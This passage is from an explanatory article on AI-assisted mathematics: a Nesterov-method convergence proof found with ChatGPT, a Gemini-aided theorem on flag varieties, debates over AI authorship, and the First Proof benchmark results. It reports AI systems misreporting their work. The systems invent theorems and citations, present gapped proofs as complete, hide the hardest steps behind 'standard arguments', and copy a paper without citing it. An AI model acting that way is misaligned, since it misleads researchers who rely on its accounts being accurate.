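With both bounds, mathematicians could show that the distance from the path to each minimizer approaches a limit, which implies convergence. The new proof needs only the difference between two squared distances, and subtracting the energies gives that difference without either integral.

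Nesterov's method corresponds to exactly r = 3, so the case that standard techniques missed was the original one. *Rate of convergence of the Nesterov accelerated gradient method* (2017), by Attouch, Zaki Chbani and Hassan Riahi, had already called it the critical case. Jang and Ryu suspected that the two integrals might be infinite at r = 3 even when the path converges. If so, any attempt to bound them would have failed, which would help to explain why specialists had missed such a short proof.

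### From the path back to the steps

On 21 October, Ryu used the social network X to announce the result for the smooth path. Nesterov's method takes separate steps, so the original problem was still open. Jang and Ryu gave ChatGPT the text of the first proof, stated the theorem they wanted for the step-by-step method, and asked for a proof using the same ideas. They announced that result on 24 October.

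The main idea carries over well. Let dₖ be the difference between the squared distances from xₖ to the two supposed cluster points. Subtracting two energies now leads to

dₖ₊₁ = dₖ + (1/tₖ) × (cₖ − dₖ),

where the numbers cₖ approach a limit and tₖ is a sequence in Nesterov's method that is never larger than k + 1. At each step, d closes a fraction 1/tₖ of the gap between itself and a target that is settling down. These fractions shrink, but no faster than 1/(k + 1), so their sum is infinite and d eventually reaches the limit of the target. If they had shrunk like 1/k² from k = 2 onwards, half of the original gap would have remained for ever. The rest of the proof is the same as step 5.

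On the same day, Boţ and colleagues sent Jang and Ryu a manuscript that also proved the step-by-step case. They had built on the post of 21 October but worked independently of the second announcement. Their theorem also covers spaces with infinitely many dimensions, in a weaker sense of convergence, and FISTA, a widely used relative of Nesterov's method for functions that may have sharp corners.

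They also described Ryu's first proof of the step-by-step case as "unnecessarily convoluted". Jang and Ryu later simplified it with a lemma that Boţ and colleagues had pointed out. Jang and Ryu used the same approach for the optimized gradient method, a newer algorithm whose worst-case guarantee is twice as good as Nesterov's.

Once the first proof was public, three specialists finished the original problem in only three days. This suggests that the hard part was finding the idea for the smooth path, which took Ryu three evenings.

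Other mathematicians have since used the result. *Trajectory convergence and o(t⁻²) rates for Nesterov accelerated primal-dual dynamics* (2026) uses a similar argument with two cluster points for problems whose solutions must also satisfy constraints, and it covers the case r = 3. In *A unified continuous-discrete framework for Nesterov acceleration*, He and Fang (2026) refer to the convergence of the points as established.

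### With less guidance

Jang and Ryu also tested whether the model could solve the smooth-path problem without three evenings of help. They gave it the problem in a single prompt, and by their account it succeeded on the third trial. When they asked models to prove the step-by-step case directly, the models failed.

The choice of problem mattered a great deal. Ryu followed the common practice in optimization theory of starting with the smooth version, because the equations are cleaner and the ideas often transfer. The models that went straight to the harder version did not find the proof, although a model could translate the smooth proof to the harder version once it had that proof to copy from.

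### The claim that Jang and Ryu withdrew

An early version of the paper also claimed results for r between 1 and 3, where the friction is weaker, and described the extension as "relatively straightforward". But step 1 of the proof requires the path to stay within a bounded region. Neither the model nor the mathematicians could prove this in general for r below 3, so the early version left it as an open problem.

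Jang and Ryu also withdrew the other claims for this range, which they had taken from the model without checking them closely. They had checked the main theorem more than three times and asked a student to verify it, but they were less careful with the extension, a side result that seemed to follow from a proof they already trusted. When a model is wrong 80% of the time, its minor claims need as much checking as the main theorem, but it is hard to stay that vigilant after the exciting part is over.

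### The proof in the appendix

The January 2026 version of the paper includes a proof that the model wrote for the smooth path. Jang and Ryu call the proof correct, but it has a serious gap.

The argument depends on a quantity that contains a subtracted integral. The model wrote, without giving a reason, that this quantity is bounded below, meaning that it can't fall past some fixed level. The energy in step 2 is bounded below because it is a sum of terms that are never negative. Subtracting an integral removes that guarantee, because if the integral grows without limit, the whole quantity may fall without limit. The proof therefore needs the missing reason, and a program that checks formal proofs would have rejected the step without it.

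The model derived an integral bound from this statement. Bounds of this kind are used for r above 3, but Jang and Ryu, in the main part of the same paper, suspected they might fail at r = 3. A later step, about a set of times with finite measure (roughly, finite total length), is also doubtful, because such a set can still include moments arbitrarily far in the future.

The theorem still holds, because the proof in the main part of the paper uses no such integrals. But the appendix is weaker evidence than it seems that the model could prove the theorem alone. Two experts on this problem accepted the appendix's argument, which shows how persuasive a fluent argument can be when readers know that its conclusion is true.

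### An infinitely long path to the minimum

Three months later, Ryu himself published the result that disproves the bound. In *Nesterov Flow May Travel Infinitely Long to Converge to a Minimizer* (2026), he constructed a convex function for which the path converges at r = 3, but both integrals and the length of the path are infinite.

Near its lowest point, the function looks almost like a cone. On a true cone the slope stays the same all the way to the tip. Here it fades, but very slowly: at distance u from the minimum it is 1 ÷ (−log u), which is about 0.07 at a distance of one millionth and still about 0.04 at a millionth of that. Further out, an extra slope on one side gives the rolling ball a sideways push. Once the ball is in the symmetric region near the minimum, its sideways speed obeys

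sideways speed = κ ÷ (t³ × distance from the minimum),

where κ is a constant greater than zero. This resembles the conservation of angular momentum, which makes skaters spin faster when they pull in their arms. The distance shrinks at least as fast as a multiple of (log t)/t². Substituting this into the formula shows that the sideways speed is at least a multiple of

1 ÷ (t × log t).

Adding this up over time gives log(log t), which grows without limit, so the path is infinitely long. But log(log t) grows very slowly. When t is 1 followed by a hundred zeros, it is only about 5.4.

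The height above the minimum also falls slowly, staying above a multiple of 1 ÷ (t² × log t). So t times the height is at least a multiple of the same expression, 1 ÷ (t × log t), and the first integral is infinite. A short calculation with the energies shows that the second is infinite too. Some mathematicians had tried to prove convergence by bounding these integrals for every differentiable convex function, but no such bound exists.

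The division of work had changed since October. Ryu, who had by then taken leave to work at OpenAI, wrote that the proofs were "due entirely to an internal model at OpenAI" and that his role was to digest them and make the write-up clearer. This time he didn't say how many attempts had failed, so the paper doesn't show whether the new model was wrong less often or whether someone or something other than Ryu filtered out its mistakes.

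Boţ and colleagues had doubted that the corresponding sums for Nesterov's step-by-step method are always finite, and the counterexample doesn't settle the question. That method needs a finite L to set the length of its steps, but the gradient of the function in the counterexample changes too abruptly near the minimum for any finite L.

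## What did AI add to a proof in algebraic geometry, and whose idea was it?

Ernest Ryu had to pick useful ideas out of proofs that were mostly wrong, whereas Ravi Vakil and four colleagues got correct proofs from Google's Gemini tools, but only for simple cases of a theorem in algebraic geometry. The tools could not prove the general case until the mathematicians noticed something in the proofs of the simple cases.

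### Flags and maps

A flag in three-dimensional space is a line through the origin together with a plane that contains it. In a space of n + 1 dimensions, a complete flag has n nested parts, with dimensions 1, 2 and so on up to n. The flag variety is the space whose points are these complete flags.

In the simplest case, n = 1, a flag is a line through the origin of a plane, and its slope identifies it. If the slopes are complex numbers, the possible slopes, including infinity, form a sphere.

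A map of the sphere into the flag variety assigns a flag to every point t of the sphere. Polynomials in t describe how the line and the plane move as t moves. For example, the line might pass through the point (t², t, 1). The highest power of t is 2, so the line has degree 2. The plane has its own degree, which comes from the polynomials in its equation. A flag with n parts therefore has n degrees, d₁ to dₙ. Quanta Magazine called these maps embeddings, but they can assign the same flag to two different points.

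Bryan and colleagues studied the maps that send one chosen point of the sphere to a fixed flag. Their theorem requires the degrees to be positive and increase with the dimension (0 < d₁ < d₂ < … < dₙ).

### Counting the maps

The theorem is easiest to understand as a count. Replace the complex numbers with a finite field, a number system with q elements in which you can add, subtract, multiply and divide. The remainders on division by 5 in the Kakeya problem are an example. There are now only finitely many maps with given degrees, and their number is

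|GLₙ| × q^(D − n²).

Here |GLₙ| is the number of invertible n-by-n matrices with entries in the field, and D is twice the sum of the degrees.

For n = 1 and degree d, you can check this by hand. A map is a pair of polynomials with no common factor. The first begins with tᵈ and the second has degree at most d − 1. Each has d free coefficients, so there are q²ᵈ pairs, including those with common factors.

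Let N(d) be the number of pairs without a common factor. Every pair is one of these, possibly of lower degree, multiplied by a polynomial that begins with tᵏ for some k. There are qᵏ such polynomials, so

q^(2d) = N(d) + q × N(d − 1) + q² × N(d − 2) + …

Write the same equation for d − 1 and multiply it by q:

q^(2d − 1) = q × N(d − 1) + q² × N(d − 2) + …

Subtracting gives

N(d) = q^(2d) − q^(2d − 1) = (q − 1)q^(2d − 1).

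This agrees with the theorem, because an invertible 1-by-1 matrix is a nonzero number, and there are q − 1 of those. With q = 3 and d = 2, the number of maps is 81 − 27 = 54.

For n = 2, the first column of an invertible matrix can be any of q² − 1 nonzero columns. The second can be any column that isn't a multiple of the first, which leaves q² − q choices. The product is q(q − 1)²(q + 1), and the theorem gives

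(q − 1)²(q + 1)q^(2d₁ + 2d₂ − 3)

maps. For q = 2 and degrees 1 and 2, that is 1 × 3 × 8 = 24.

### Equal counts, different shapes

As the degrees go to infinity, the space of polynomial maps comes to resemble the space of all continuous maps. Quanta Magazine reported that Vakil's team had examples suggesting this happens very quickly and set out to prove it. The theorem doesn't imply that the spaces have the same shape at finite degrees, though a reader could easily conclude that it does.

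It concerns the counts and a related algebraic quantity, the class of a space in the Grothendieck ring. You work out the class by cutting the space into pieces and adding up their classes. A sphere, for instance, has the same class as a plane plus a point. The class determines the count over a finite field but not how the pieces fit together.

Bryan and colleagues give an example with n = 1 and degree 2. The theorem matches the space of maps with a simpler space, where each point consists of one nonzero number and three unrestricted numbers. Over the complex numbers, you can continuously shrink the simpler space to a circle. The space of maps contains a two-dimensional sphere that you can't shrink to a point without leaving the space, so the two spaces have different shapes even though their counts agree.

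Bryan and Elek had already proved that the spaces are the same for the lowest allowed degrees, 1, 2, …, n. The team conjectures that rational cohomology, a coarser description of shape, agrees with that of the limit for all the degrees in the theorem.

### The exchange with Gemini

Bryan, Elek and Vakil began with the counting formula as a conjecture they had tested with conventional algebra software. Freddie Manners and George Salafatinos, who then worked for DeepMind, joined them. They used Deep Think, which is publicly available, and FullProof, an unreleased system that Salafatinos had built on Gemini. None of the systems had internet access.

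1. The mathematicians wrote a ladder of sub-problems. The first question in one early version asked how the model would interpret the degrees, to make sure it had understood. The next asked for the counts for n = 1 and degrees 1, 2 and 3, with a rigorous proof, and the third for n = 2 with degrees 2 and 3. Sometimes the team submitted the whole ladder at once. At other times they went one rung at a time and included the correct answers so far.
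2. The systems correctly proved several special cases, including n = 2 for all degrees with d₁ < d₂.
3. They could not generalize these proofs, even with the successful solutions in the prompt.
4. The mathematicians studied the proofs and found a step that they could see how to extend to every n.
5. They wrote a new set of questions that hinted at this approach.
6. The systems then proved the counting formula for every n.
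7. Given those solutions, they also proved the stronger theorem about classes.

No system proved the general formula from the original ladder without help. The mathematicians then wrote the paper from scratch, except for marked excerpts of AI output in an appendix. Some of their proofs only broadly resemble the AI's.

The appendix includes FullProof's proof for n = 2, which shows what the mathematicians had to work with. It describes the moving line by three polynomials and the moving plane by three more. If you fix the line and allow the plane's polynomials to have common factors, there are

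q^(2d₂ − d₁)

choices for the plane. Only the degrees appear in this formula, so every line of degree d₁ gives the same number. FullProof used this as one step in a longer calculation. The mathematicians saw it as a special case of something general, and realised that they could build a flag one part at a time and multiply the numbers of choices.

One of the new prompts asked for exactly this. Its first question was about moving lines alone. The second asked how many moving planes contain a given moving line in a space of any dimension. The third asked for the full count. The prompt did not give the answer to the second question, but the question itself revealed most of the strategy.

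The systems also helped find the theorem's limits. When the team asked whether the key lemma had a counterpart for shapes, a model produced a counterexample closely related to the one with degree 2. Bryan and colleagues say they did not follow the model's justification very closely, but their paper gives its own argument.

### The key lemma

Suppose you have already chosen some parts of the moving flag. Choosing the next part amounts to choosing a list of r polynomials with no common factor and with fixed leading coefficients, up to scaling. The parts you chose earlier determine the degrees of these polynomials. One earlier choice might lead to degrees 1 and 3, and another to degrees 2 and 2. The lemma says that only the sum of the degrees, s, affects the number of lists, which is

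qˢ − q^(s − r + 1).

For example, take q = 3 and let the leading coefficients be 1 and 0. With degrees 1 and 3, the first polynomial is t + a, which has 3 choices, and the second has three free coefficients, which give 27 choices. In a third of the 81 pairs, t + a divides the second polynomial, so 54 remain. With degrees 2 and 2, the pairs are the maps from the n = 1 example, and there are also 54. But the two spaces of pairs have different shapes over the complex numbers.

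The proof uses the same subtraction as for n = 1. If common factors are allowed, each polynomial has as many free coefficients as its degree, so there are qˢ lists however the degrees are divided. Lowering every degree by 1 reduces the sum by r and leaves q^(s − r) lists. The number of lists without a common factor is qˢ − q · q^(s − r).

You can lower every degree only if each is at least 1, and the condition d₁ < d₂ < … < dₙ guarantees this. Without that condition, the formula can fail. For example, if both degrees are 1 and q = 2, there are 8 maps, but the formula gives 6.

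For degrees 1 and 2 with q = 2, the lemma gives 8 − 2 = 6 moving lines and then 8 − 4 = 4 planes for each line, so 6 × 4 = 24, as found earlier. Multiplying is enough for counts, but for classes the mathematicians also had to divide the space of earlier choices into regions where the polynomials' degrees stay the same. An anonymous referee noticed that an argument in an earlier version of the paper needed an extra assumption about the number system. The assumption holds for finite fields and for the complex numbers, so the counting formula was never in doubt.

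### Whose idea was it?

Vakil told Quanta Magazine that the proof of the simpler case was "the real thing", because its clarity gave the team a new idea. But he wondered whether that idea was the team's or the model's. He first said he would have found the proof given enough time, then that he wasn't sure, and finally that the paper might very possibly not have happened without the model's help.

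His uncertainty is reasonable. The AI's text contained the n = 2 case of the idea, but the systems could not use it for larger n, even when given that text. People recognised that the idea was general, which is arguably the most important step in the proof. But the lemma has a short proof, and specialists might well have found it once they had a clear account of the case n = 2, though nobody tested how long that would have taken.

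Part of the idea was already in a 2016 theorem by Benson Farb and Jesse Wolfson, which implied the lemma for polynomials of equal degree over number systems such as the complex numbers. That work was probably in Gemini's training data, and Bryan and colleagues note many similarities between the proofs. But they judged that the AI's output was not especially close to that work or to any other source they knew, and called the contribution "a genuine combination of synthesis, retrieval, generalization and innovation".

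It can be just as hard to trace where a person's idea came from. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász, who worked with DeepMind on knots in 2021, describes how someone can forget a conversation and later "independently" rediscover an idea from it. He compares this to a language model that has the conversation in its training data.

A later case had a similar division of work. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes an AI agent that disproved a conjecture about matroids, which are abstract patterns of dependence, by finding a counterexample in about five hours. The human authors turned its construction into a general method and used that to disprove a second conjecture. The agent had not made the connection, though nobody had asked it about the second conjecture.

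In their paper on hypercubes, Ellenberg and colleagues thanked AlphaEvolve "for stimulating discussions", the way mathematicians usually thank a colleague. They also credited Adam Wagner of DeepMind with "essential contributions" but wrote, without explaining why, that he "cannot be named as a coauthor for technical reasons". Manners and Salafatinos, who also worked for DeepMind, are listed as authors on the flag paper. An author list is therefore an imperfect record of who contributed, even among people.

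### Should an AI be an author?

Authors get credit for a paper and are responsible for it, and the usual objection to listing an AI as an author is that it can't take responsibility. The London Mathematical Society's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) bars generative AI tools from authorship in the society's journals because they can't be accountable for all aspects of the work. The American Mathematical Society's *Use of Artificial Intelligence* adopts a 2023 statement from the Committee on Publication Ethics, which adds that a tool can't declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright. Vakil was the American society's president when he wondered aloud whether the idea was the model's. Medical editors have a similar rule in ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*.

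This is a good reason to require a human signature, but it doesn't settle who deserves the credit. In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Guo (2026) argues that AI is a tool and that credit belongs to indispensable human input, such as choosing the problem or making a decisive observation. Guo would give no credit for anything that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. By that measure, the flag team would get credit for the conjecture and the general lemma. But as the tools improve, a newer model may be able to prove the theorem from a single prompt, and people would then lose credit for work that was indispensable when they did it.

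Others would give some credit to the people who build the systems. On the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Lance Fortnow argued that a model becomes a tool once its developer releases it, so outside users need not list the company as a coauthor, even if a single prompt solved the problem. He thinks they should still disclose what the model did. If someone built an AI mathematician that needed no prompts, Fortnow would name that person as author of its papers. The flag paper is consistent with this view, since the builder of the unreleased FullProof is an author and the developers of Deep Think are not. Liu thinks the builders contribute far less to human understanding than the people who solve a problem with the tools, who in turn contribute less than those who explain the solution.

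The main argument for naming the AI is accuracy. In a statement included in Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*, OpenAI wrote that claiming human authorship for a wholly AI-generated proof would misrepresent how the result was produced. The company itself took responsibility for the proofs' correctness. In October 2026 it released 722 manuscripts credited to "OpenAI", with no human authors, according to Liu. A company can answer for errors and sign a copyright agreement, so crediting one partly meets the journals' objection without making a program an author. But readers can't tell from a company's name which person understands the proof well enough to answer questions about it.

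Fortnow also described a thought experiment that complicates the view of AI as a tool. You write a paper with a student by email, and each of you does half the work. You then discover that the student was mostly forwarding your messages to ChatGPT and sending back its replies. Fortnow would remove the student as an author, but thought it would feel strange to present the paper as yours alone.

Giovanni Mongardi goes further in a comment quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) on Mastodon. Mathematicians condemn anyone who buys a finished paper, learns what is in it and signs it. Mongardi doubts that anyone could distinguish this from giving a known question to a language model, understanding the answer and writing it up. He concludes that nobody could claim authorship of results in a world where AI proves them. His argument applies better to results where the only human contribution is a single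 prompt than to the flag paper, where the team's own idea came between the AI's first proofs and its last.

The Leiden Declaration on AI and mathematics takes the opposite position, that credit and responsibility "continue to belong to humans". It also asks mathematicians to disclose their use of AI. The declaration grew out of a meeting of about 60 researchers and policymakers, Scientific American reported. According to Silicon Reckoner's *mathematics is not rational really*, the mathematician Tim Gowers objected to the passage on authorship when explaining why he had not endorsed the declaration.

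### The rules on preprints, and disclosure

Most of the papers in the Quanta article first appeared on arXiv, the main repository for mathematics preprints. In January 2023, arXiv ruled out AI authors, explaining in an announcement reproduced by UKSG (2023) that a program can't take responsibility for a paper or agree to the repository's terms. Authors must report any significant use of generative AI, and each is fully responsible for the contents "irrespective of how the contents were generated", according to the policy text in Research and Innovation Portsmouth's *ChatGPT continues to make headlines* (2023).

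In May 2026, arXiv introduced a one-year ban for authors if moderators find clear evidence that they submitted AI output without checking it, TechSpot reported. arXiv still permits AI as a research tool. Specialists in research integrity welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026). *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) explains that arXiv also tightened its limit on how often people may submit papers, effective 1 October. Monthly submissions had almost doubled in two years, from 20,569 to 40,363.

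These rules leave it to authors to say how credit is divided. Trombetti (2026), in *ProofForum*, asks "Who has actually contributed what?" when an AI produces a proof after hundreds or thousands of prompts, which the list of authors doesn't show. Under guidance from MIT, researchers should acknowledge major AI contributions in papers and talks. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, wants journals and conferences to require detailed disclosure, and opens his essay with his own. He used a language model to find examples and legal precedents, to recall words he could only describe and to help with the bibliography, but he did all the writing.

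Bryan and colleagues disclosed much more than most authors do, including sample prompts, a complete AI proof and where the systems got stuck. But they printed only a few of the many prompts they tried and didn't say how many failed, so readers can't work out a success rate.

Schmitt disclosed more about how he used AI for his theorem on descendant integrals. He linked to several of the conversations, so readers can see which prompts led to which results. He also listed his subscriptions, which cost $140 a month in total, and said that Claude had drafted parts of the section describing how he used AI.

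## How did AI do on research questions with unpublished answers?

First Proof began from a fixed list of problems, so it can give a rough success rate, unlike the papers on Nesterov's method and on flags. A fair test also needs problems whose answers aren't on the internet, because a model that proves a published theorem may have found the proof online rather than worked it out. Unsolved problems avoid this difficulty, but if every system fails on one, it may be too hard for anyone.

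For First Proof, eleven mathematicians chose ten questions from their own research that they had answered but not yet published. They released the questions on 5 February 2026, posted the answers in encrypted form, and revealed them at the end of 13 February. Until then, anyone could try the questions with any AI system. Each known proof was about five pages or less, and most of the questions were lemmas, minor theorems that help to prove larger ones. Abouzaid and colleagues stressed that the questions test only the last stage of research, after someone has chosen the question and developed the concepts needed to state it.

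### A question about roots

The fourth question, from Nikhil Srivastava, is about polynomials whose roots are all real numbers. It uses a quantity Φ that measures how crowded the roots are. For each root, you add up 1 ÷ (this root − another root) over all the other roots and square the total. Φ is the sum of these squares.

The polynomial x² − 1 has roots 1 and −1, so Φ = (1/2)² + (−1/2)² = 1/2, and 1/Φ = 2. The roots of x² − 4 are further apart, and 1/Φ = 8. A certain rule combines two polynomials of the same degree into a third. In this case it gives x² − 5, for which 1/Φ = 10, exactly the sum of 2 and 8. Srivastava asked whether

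1/Φ(combined) ≥ 1/Φ(first) + 1/Φ(second)

for polynomials of every degree. For quadratics the two sides are always equal, as a few lines of algebra confirm. The inequality is true in general, but any proof must use the fact that the roots are real, because it fails for some other polynomials.

### The organisers' own trial

Just before the release, the organisers tried the questions on two public systems, ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think. Only the ninth and tenth questions received essentially correct answers. On Srivastava's question, the only attempt at the general case did not use the real roots, so it could not have worked.

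Although the answers were unpublished, searching the literature could still help the AI. Question 9 extends a theorem that its contributor, Joe Kileel, had published in 2024. On question 10, the best AI answer was more efficient than Tammy Kolda's own, and she planned to borrow from it. She then searched online and found its main idea in an earlier paper, which the answer had not cited. For question 1, Martin Hairer's website already had a short sketch of the proof, which ChatGPT cited as if it were a detailed proof.

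Several wrong answers solved an easier problem. Question 3 required a random process that settles into certain probabilities but isn't defined by the formula for those probabilities. The models gave a standard recipe that needs that formula. Question 2 required a single function that works in every case, but some answers built a different function for each case. One answer to question 5 attributed the result to a paper that does not exist.

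### The companies' attempts

OpenAI used an unreleased model that was still in training. OpenAI's chief scientist first said that six of the ten answers had a high chance of being correct. By 20 February, when the company published *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), it had withdrawn its answer to question 2 after reading the organisers' comments and other mathematicians' analysis.

Google DeepMind used Aletheia, a research agent built on Gemini Deep Think, and emailed its answers to the organisers 52 minutes before the deadline. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) report that it answered six questions correctly. It gave no answer to the other four. The team had designed it to withhold doubtful answers because they thought many mathematicians would accept fewer solutions if those were more reliable.

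| Question | Field | Public models in the organisers' trial | OpenAI | Aletheia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stochastic analysis | Wrong | Unconfirmed | No answer |
| 2 | Representation theory | Wrong | Withdrawn | Correct |
| 3 | Algebraic combinatorics | Wrong | Unconfirmed | No answer |
| 4 | Roots of polynomials | Wrong | Likely correct | No answer |
| 5 | Algebraic topology | Right statement, flawed proof | Likely correct | Correct |
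| 6 | Spectral graph theory | Incomplete | Likely correct | No answer |
| 7 | Lattices in Lie groups | Wrong | Unconfirmed | Correct |
| 8 | Symplectic geometry | Repairable gap | Unconfirmed | Correct, by 5 votes to 2 |
| 9 | Tensor analysis | Correct | Likely correct | Correct |
| 10 | Numerical linear algebra | Correct | Likely correct | Correct |

Together the two companies' systems cover eight questions, all except 1 and 3, but they overlap on only three.

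### What "over half" means

Quanta Magazine reported that AI had solved over half of the questions. This could refer to Aletheia's six or the combined total of eight, but not to OpenAI's five, which is exactly half of the ten.

Aletheia's six answers also come from two versions of the agent, which ran on different Gemini models. One version answered four questions correctly, and the other answered five, or half the questions, if the disputed question 8 counts. Mathematicians at Google chose the better answer to each question, but nobody helped write or edit the answers.

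OpenAI gave its model more help. Staff sometimes suggested that it retry a strategy that had looked promising, and they asked it to expand some proofs after experts had commented on them. For some questions they picked the best of a few attempts. OpenAI conceded that the process was "not as clean as we would like". It also kept training the model during the week. At first the model solved only questions 9 and 10, and it solved the others later.

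The organisers did not grade any answers. Google consulted at least two academic mathematicians on each question, some of whom were partly affiliated with the company. It counted an answer as correct if the answer was publishable after minor revisions. The seven experts on question 8 essentially agreed about the mathematics and none found an error, but they disagreed about whether the proof was detailed enough to meet that standard.

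"Over half" therefore fairly describes the combined results of the companies' best unreleased systems, with some selection by people. An ordinary mathematician, without access to those systems, could not have done as well that week. The public models solved two questions, and other groups that combined several models solved one more (Howlett, 2026, *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*).

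### The first reports, and Daniel Litt's view

The first press reports were sceptical. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, published just after the answers came out, said that AI "is not about to replace mathematicians" and described most of the submissions as "very convincing nonsense". Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate who had used AI to solve a problem posed by Paul Erdős, was "somewhat disappointed".

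A month later the same magazine published Howlett's article, in which Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, said they were "quite impressed". By then Google had made its answers public and experts had found time to read the proofs. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto had expected two or three clearly correct answers from public models, which was about right. But the overall performance was better than he expected, and he thought the models had solved perhaps eight questions between them. He said they had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage".

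The results prompted Litt to write an essay, *Mathematics in the Library of Babel*, which he posted on 20 February. He imagines a library in which superintelligent AI has written down every possible proof. Mathematicians could no longer prove anything new, but Litt thinks they would be delighted and get straight to work, because the library would be too vast to understand without exploring it. "The job now is to try to understand things," he told Howlett.

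This argument about why mathematicians would still have work would hold even if AI had answered all ten questions. Litt and the sceptics largely agreed about the results. Most of what the models wrote was worthless, but the output still seemed to include a correct proof for eight of the ten questions. How impressive that is depends largely on who has to find the correct proofs.

### A controlled second batch

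The organisers designed the next batch as a formal benchmark, with ten new problems from outside contributors. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe how they closed the gaps in the February experiment:

- **Problems.** Each had an unpublished proof of at most eight pages, which another expert checked. The contributors wrote down in advance how hard they thought the problem was. They also agreed not to work for AI companies during the project.
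- **Systems.** Only public models could take part, alone or inside a harness, which is software that calls models many times to plan, write and check an answer. The organisers turned down offers to test companies' internal models, according to Harvard FAS.
- **Testing.** The organisers ran every system themselves. Each had 24 hours and one attempt, with no human help.
- **Grading.** Thirty experts refereed the solutions, which carried animal names such as Ocelot and Badger in place of the systems' names. At least two referees read each one.

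A solution passed if it was rated essentially flawless or in need of minor revisions. A mathematical error counted as minor only if the referee would trust a competent specialist to fix it without another check. Correct solutions passed no matter how badly they were written.

One of the four systems was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, with a short prompt from OpenAI. Two others were harnesses built mainly on the same model. A team that included Johannes Schmitt made ProofCouncil, and a group co-led by Terence Tao at the University of California, Los Angeles, made the other. The fourth, Princeton's Momus, used Gemini 3.1 Pro and had technical faults during the run.

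| Problem | Field | ProofCouncil | UCLA harness | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Momus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computability theory | Minor revisions | Minor revisions | Minor revisions | Reject |
| 2 | Discrete geometry | Minor revisions | Minor revisions | Minor revisions | Reject |
| 3 | Discrete probability | Minor revisions | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 4 | Metric geometry | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
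| 5 | Random differential equations | Flawless | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 6 | Lattice theory | No output | Flawless | Flawless | Reject |
| 7 | Combinatorial topology | Flawless | Minor revisions | Flawless | Minor revisions |
| 8 | Matroids | Reject | Major revisions | Reject | Reject |
| 9 | Algebraic combinatorics | Minor revisions | Minor revisions | Minor revisions | Reject |
| 10 | Von Neumann algebras | Major revisions | Reject | Major revisions | Reject |
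| **Passed** | | **6** | **5** | **5** | **1** |
| **Cost** | | **$3,186** | **$4,799** | **$117** | **$1,014** |

ProofCouncil did not solve problem 6 because of errors in its connection to OpenAI's servers. The organisers thought it would probably have solved it otherwise, which is why Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* gave the best score as "six or seven". Nature reported that the models fell short of top mathematicians.

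The harnesses added little for their cost. ProofCouncil cost 27 times as much as ChatGPT and passed one more problem, while the UCLA harness cost 41 times as much and passed the same five problems as ChatGPT. The organisers had tried the candidate problems on several weaker public models and dropped two because of what the models found in the literature. Those models solved none of the final ten. This screening may have made the list a little harder for AI than a random sample of research problems.

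### How the answers went wrong

Problem 3 illustrates the most common failure. Suppose a company's shareholders each independently vote yes with probability p. For which values of p do the yes voters hold at least a fraction p of the shares with probability at least p, however the shares are divided?

It fails for p = 0.4. With three equal shareholders, at least two must vote yes, and the chance of that is

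3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352.

The same example works for every p between 1/3 and 1/2, and an example with two equal shareholders rules out every p between 1/2 and 1. The difficult range is below 1/3. The contributors had proved the inequality only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, by linking it to an almost 40-year-old conjecture that is still only partly solved.

ChatGPT and the UCLA harness both produced "proofs" for the whole range up to 1/3. Each relied on two lemmas attributed to papers that don't contain them, and one of the UCLA lemmas is false. ProofCouncil gave a narrower but correct proof of the inequality for p = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and for fractions 2/k with k at least 6, which seems to be new. However, it missed the link to the conjecture.

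Referees saw the same pattern in other solutions, which often covered routine steps in great detail and then skipped the hardest one with a phrase such as "standard arguments" or a false citation. On problem 4, ChatGPT's answer quoted a theorem by Larry Guth, who had contributed the problem. The theorem would have settled the question immediately, but it does not exist. On problem 5, ChatGPT's answer cited a real result but changed "almost everywhere" to "everywhere", an error that Abouzaid and colleagues thought a non-expert would struggle to spot.

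Correct solutions had flaws too. Richard Schwartz had recently proved that a paper strip must be more than √3 (about 1.73) times as long as it is wide to form a Möbius band. For problem 2, he changed the setting so that nobody could simply quote his theorem, and wrote that a correct solution unlike his own would leave him "wildly impressed". All three solutions that passed followed his paper. ProofCouncil's solution adapted some of it line by line, reusing its terminology and letter labels, without citing it. The organisers wrote that referees would have flagged this as plagiarism in a human author's work.

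ProofCouncil's proof for problem 5 was the most impressive. It used a different approach from the contributors' proof, which had taken them four to five weeks, and established a stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated it essentially flawless. In an August essay on AI and mathematics, Tao cited this batch as his only example of evidence about what AI can do, though he had helped lead one of the teams.

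### The comparison with graduate students

The Quanta article also compared the models with people who had finished graduate school. The First Proof questions roughly suit that comparison, since Scientific American described them as the kind of problem one might give a talented graduate student. But the contributors' estimates from the second batch show that this is a poor way to measure the models.

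They thought an advanced graduate student could solve problem 8, and that a strong third- or fourth-year student could solve problem 10 in two or three weeks. No system passed either. Problem 6 came out of four to five months of serious work by two professional mathematicians, but ChatGPT solved it for $11. Guth spent about a third of his working time for two weeks on problem 4, and no system made substantial progress on it. A problem's difficulty for people did not reliably predict whether the models could solve it.

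The models' breadth is also unlike a student's, since no graduate student could give publishable answers in computability theory, topology and lattice theory on the same day. But a student who had finished a doctorate would rarely invent a theorem and attribute it to the person who set the question. Mohammed Abouzaid, another of the organisers, told Howlett that nobody who understood the words would make some of the first batch's errors. A doctorate also involves choosing questions and developing ideas over several years, which First Proof doesn't test. The comparison with a student is a reasonable way to describe roughly how hard some of the problems solved by the models in early 2026 were, but it is misleading about how far to trust the models.

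### The third batch

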